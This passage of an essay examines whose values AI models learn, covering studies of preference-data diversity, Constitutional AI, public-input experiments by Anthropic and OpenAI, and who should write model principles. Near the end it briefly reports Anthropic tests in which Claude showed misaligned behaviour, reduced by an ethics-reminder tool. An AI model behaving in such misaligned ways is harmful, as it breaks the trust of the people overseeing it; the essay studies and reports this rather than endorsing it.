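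The same study identifies another cause of narrowing. Teachers usually compare answers that a model has written, so they can't choose a view that none of the answers contains. When models wrote four answers independently, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a security-minded one. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

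To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues had a judge model always pick the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to a given value, as a teacher with that value might. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, none of four common training methods moved the model much towards the value. With the deliberately varied answers, fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so it is unclear whether people with those values would prefer the fine-tuned models as often.

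In staged widening, if the first group's model writes the answers that the second group compares, the second group may have no answer to choose that differs from the first group's views. The researchers used varied answers when they collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can also use the dataset to measure disagreement.

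Studies of creative and other open-ended requests point in the same direction, but the size of the effect is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers also collected 25 human judgments for each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed, which is a reason for developers to be wary of using them to settle contested questions.

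Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores need a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but answers that express different ideas in response to the same request score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. In a new set of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and without human answers we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people.

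Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, checked how many responses in one human sample had a close match in a second human sample or in an equally large set of model responses. The tasks were thinking of new uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The second human sample matched about 89 percent of the first, while five open models averaged between 35 and 47 percent. Making the models' sampling more random raised their figures to between 50 and 55 percent. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses, and pooling several models helped less with each one added. These were fairly small models doing creative tasks, so the figures can't be applied directly to values. But the method needs no list of groups or opinions, so a developer could use it after each stage to look for views that nobody had thought to test.

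### A careful few or a broad public

People who favour a small, careful group can point out that a broad source may still be unfair. Crowdworkers, chatbot users and writers of web pages mostly select themselves, so averaging over more of them doesn't make them representative. Some of their ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. The average of such answers can be very stable without matching anyone's view.

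They can also argue that a model shouldn't learn some views, even common ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) limits Overton pluralism to reasonable answers and warns of false balance if developers set the limits badly. Kirk and colleagues ask whether legitimate feedback has limits, since people may prefer things that harm themselves or others. For example, some participants wanted more humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm.

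These are good reasons to vet teachers for care and to exclude a short list of views, but not to let a few people decide contested questions for everyone else. If someone gives the same answer after time to reflect, it is a real opinion, whether or not the first group shares it. A random sample of the public also avoids self-selection better than a handpicked group does. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, and Kirk and colleagues note that people's circumstances may affect how well placed they are to define harm. The first group could easily dismiss a complaint that none of its members has had reason to make.

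The case for including a broad public is that people affected by a model have a claim to influence it, and they may have very little influence if they are consulted late. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data usually did little to change the opinions of models they had already fine-tuned. The first group's model may also write the answers that later teachers compare and set the standard for admitting those teachers, so thousands of people could take part without changing much. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that heavy reliance on American text in pretraining elevates the values of the dominant contributors and marginalizes others.

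Supporters of staging can reply that developers could prevent much of this entrenchment. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO results and Zhang and colleagues' varied answers suggest that later data can change a model if it offers real alternatives. Learning from everyone from the start wouldn't be neutral either, because the model already leans towards the values of the people who wrote its pretraining text. Taking part also doesn't guarantee influence. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation remains "thin" when the people who give feedback don't share in the benefits or profits.

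The case for starting with a few careful people is stronger on questions with checkable answers and for a short list of serious harms. On contested questions, the case against it is stronger because the first group's values may become entrenched, and starting with a few people is defensible only if later groups can correct them. Before the public joins, a developer can test whether such correction would work. It could pick contested questions on which the first group agrees, write answers on both sides, and train a copy of the model on comparisons that favour, by 60 to 40, the side the first group rejects. If the copy still gives that side's answer only 14 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the developer should change the training method before asking the public to teach.

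## Widening who writes the principles

Some models learn values partly from a written document, and the people who write it may be the smallest group a model learns from. Adding raters doesn't widen that group. The best-known documents are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies have asked outsiders about their principles, so there is a public record of what happens when a developer tries to widen this group.

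### How a document enters training

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list, and rewrites the answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on human comparisons.

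Suppose the list has 60 principles and the second phase uses 200,000 comparisons. Each principle sets the standard for about 3,300 of them. About eight vetted teachers, making 400 comparisons each, would together influence as many.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long essay that explains its reasons, not a list of short rules. Claude models use it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers and conversations in which the constitution's values matter.

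The connection between the document and the model is looser at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is written mainly for people, and staff use different training methods for different parts of it. They usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do now. Models can fall short because training hasn't caught up with the text, or because they gave the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A change that outsiders make to the document may therefore not change the model.

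### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

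Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. The researchers selected statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains 80 percent of the people. If 95 percent of that group and 40 percent of the other agree with a statement, 84 percent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement that 80 percent of each group supports scores 0.64 and ranks higher, though slightly fewer people agree with it.

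Like the Community Notes formula, this stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but because it relies on consensus, it can't settle questions that divided participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. Staff also had a good deal of discretion. They supplied the first statements, removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or repetitive, and reworded the rest as instructions for comparing answers.

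About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models scored about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. The two models' answers to the OpinionQA survey questions reflected similar political views.

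The experiment shows that a usable model can be trained on a document drafted from public votes, and that changing the document probably affected the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that public authorship reduces bias in general. Training on the same sentences would have had the same effect if an employee had written them, so the benefit came from what the public thought to include. The experiment also wasn't staged, because the public's constitution replaced the company's instead of adding to it.

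Anthropic kept its own constitution for the models it sold. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, which encouraged respect for disability rights. It published no comparison with a Claude 3 trained without that principle.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's attempt covered more countries but gave participants less control over the text. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking, but did not read the Model Spec.

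OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80 percent figure counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree 50 percent of the time. The average could be 80 percent even if three-quarters of the participants agreed with the model on 90 percent of pairs and the rest on only 50 percent, in which case the Spec would predict the smaller group's preferences no better than chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

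OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In the automated method, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then had a model check whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But having a researcher read every response would be too slow for a much larger survey.

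OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company agreed to clarify that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it could allow individualized political targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed.

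The company had a good reason to reject tailored political content. Participants considered one prompt at a time, and an answer that looks harmless in a single conversation can do damage when a campaign sends a different version to each of a million voters. But the company made that judgment itself, without explaining the danger to participants and asking them again, and it didn't show them the final proposals for approval. It also said that the more authority a rule had in the Spec, the less likely changes to it would be to succeed.

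### What reached later versions of the Model Spec

The version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025 includes a rule that fits the researcher's finding about suicide. Under this rule, the model should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user hasn't stated suicidal intent. The survey may have contributed to this rule, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it did.

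OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Two reports on the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), don't connect any of the changes to the survey. Both mention that the model should approach questions objectively but may take a side if a user asks it to. Participants had already largely agreed with the Spec on objectivity, so this default isn't evidence that the survey changed anything.

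The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in more detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red-line principles unchanged. One of these commits OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. The revision dropped whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI classed the deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

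This kind of relabelling can remove a value without anyone having to argue against it. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, so people can object to the five values, though they did not vote on them. No published account seems to trace a participant's preference from the 2025 survey into the 2026 text.

It is also unclear whether the survey changed any model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well models follow the Spec, which could help answer this. OpenAI reports that newer models follow the Spec better, but a higher overall score doesn't show the effect of one clause. If the clause on political content matters in 2 percent of conversations, a general test of 1,000 prompts would include only about 20 relevant ones. A proper test would need several hundred prompts on political content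 and two models trained identically, except that one used the old wording and the other used the new.

### Anthropic's constitution and dialogues

Anthropic's 2026 constitution names a handful of people as its authors, along with several Claude models. Including the models adds less variety than it might seem to, because earlier Claude models had learned from Anthropic's earlier principles and their suggestions may partly repeat what the company's staff taught them.

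Anthropic asked people from different fields and traditions for comments while it was writing the constitution. In May, its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) announced a broader series of dialogues. The first round included scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Next, the company plans to include legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, among others.

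This order resembles staged widening. Anthropic began with traditions that have long thought about virtue and character, a reasonable choice if the aim is to learn how good character forms. It says it doesn't want Claude to adopt any one tradition's worldview. But scholars and clergy can't represent everyone in a tradition, and 15 groups leave out many others. Anthropic's announcement describes no admission test between rounds and no rule for how much any group's advice should count.

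The company hopes the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviour it tests for, but it doesn't identify any sentence in the constitution that they have changed.

These discussions have led to at least one experiment. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before taking a consequential action, and often noted its own conflict of interest. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour were markedly lower on several internal tests.

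Anthropic is still working out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think. A third version of the tool that returned only a blank message would help separate the two. If misbehaviour fell from 10 percent without the tool to 6 percent with a blank message and 4 percent with the reminder, the pause would account for two-thirds of the improvement. (These figures are invented, since Anthropic gives no rates.)

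Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whose values Claude has. The scholars contributed an idea for helping a model keep its commitments, but Anthropic had already chosen those commitments. Claude also used the tool while doing a task, so the experiment doesn't show that the dialogues changed what Claude learned in training.

### Being consulted and having a say

People are consulted if those in charge listen to them before deciding. They have a say if their judgments affect the outcome under a rule that the people in charge can't simply set aside. By this standard, the three projects differ a good deal.

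| Project | Who chose the participants | Who decided on the text | Demonstrated effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Participants' votes ranked the statements, and staff moderated and reworded them | Less bias in an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal review | None |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |

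Only the first project gave participants something close to a say in the principles, and only for an experimental model. Anthropic could accept or ignore the public's suggestions for Claude 3. In all three cases the company also chose whom to ask, so even if it had promised to follow their advice, it could have avoided an unwelcome answer by inviting different people.

A developer could extend the public's say in steps. OpenAI's Model Spec already ranks its instructions, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that a user can override just by implying a different preference. OpenAI could first let the public decide some guidelines, then the defaults that users have to override explicitly, while its staff keep control of the root rules, which include those against serious harm.

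The company would have to announce the threshold in advance. It might promise either to adopt any guideline change that at least 70 percent of every major group supports or to publish its reasons for refusing. Outsiders could then measure how much influence the public had. If 40 proposals passed the threshold and the company adopted 10, people would know it had refused the other 30 and could read why.

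### Who should write the document

OpenAI openly says that its staff decide what goes into the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of it, and representatives of many departments approve the final text. OpenAI argues that this improves quality, because no one person can keep track of all of a model's behaviour. It also finds that people can often reach consensus once they have written the trade-offs down precisely. But these people share an employer, so involving more of them does little to widen the range of interests. LLMBase makes the same point about the survey, where the company still made the final decision after asking the public.

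Critics may also worry that a company can deflect challenges to its principles by citing the 1,000 participants or 15 religious groups it consulted, even if none of them could have changed the result. OpenAI's survey is open to this criticism because its main finding was 80 percent agreement with a document participants hadn't read. Anthropic's dialogues are also meant to tell participants how the company sees AI and its risks.

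However, both companies have made the criticism easier to check. OpenAI released the survey data, listed the weaknesses of its method and acknowledged that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate. Anthropic says only that it hopes the dialogues will have an effect. A change that outsiders obtained against a company's initial wishes would be better evidence against the charge that consultation serves as cover, but neither company has described one.

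Governments could take the decision away from companies, but that has its own dangers. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Nicolas McMullan and Frazier (2026) consider changing a model's constitution the most influential way to change its alignment. They warn that regulating what constitutions contain would conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict or compel speech. They also describe the federal government's growing interest in the values that models express, citing executive orders and federal purchasing rules.

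State control could also produce a worse document. A government that wrote the principles for a widely used chatbot could teach its own political views to millions of people, and its successor could replace them with opposite ones. This is a strong argument against letting officials choose the values, but a weaker one against requiring companies to disclose who wrote a document, whom they consulted and which proposals they refused. A company could also hand some decisions to a panel of citizens chosen by lot and independent of any government.

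The best argument for having few authors is that principles have to work together. Mowshowitz points out that the five values in OpenAI's Spec often conflict, so the document is necessarily about trade-offs. Voting on each statement separately can produce a set that nobody could follow. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on two principles and one factual claim:

| | Always answer a direct question truthfully | Never tell users anything that will seriously distress them | Some truthful answers will seriously distress users |
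|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's position is inconsistent, even though each group's is consistent. A model trained to follow all three answers would be unable to respond to a patient who asks about a terminal diagnosis. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It applies to any method that approves statements one by one, including one that requires consensus between groups, because people can agree with two principles without having considered a case where they conflict.

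Somebody therefore has to edit the document as a whole, and a few people will usually do that better than 1,000. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but there is little independent advice on how to edit them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). The need for editors doesn't give them the right to make the final decision. They could resolve the contradictions, show the public how the new wording would handle difficult cases, and ask whether people accept the whole document. If people rejected it, the editors would have to revise it and ask again before any model learned from it.
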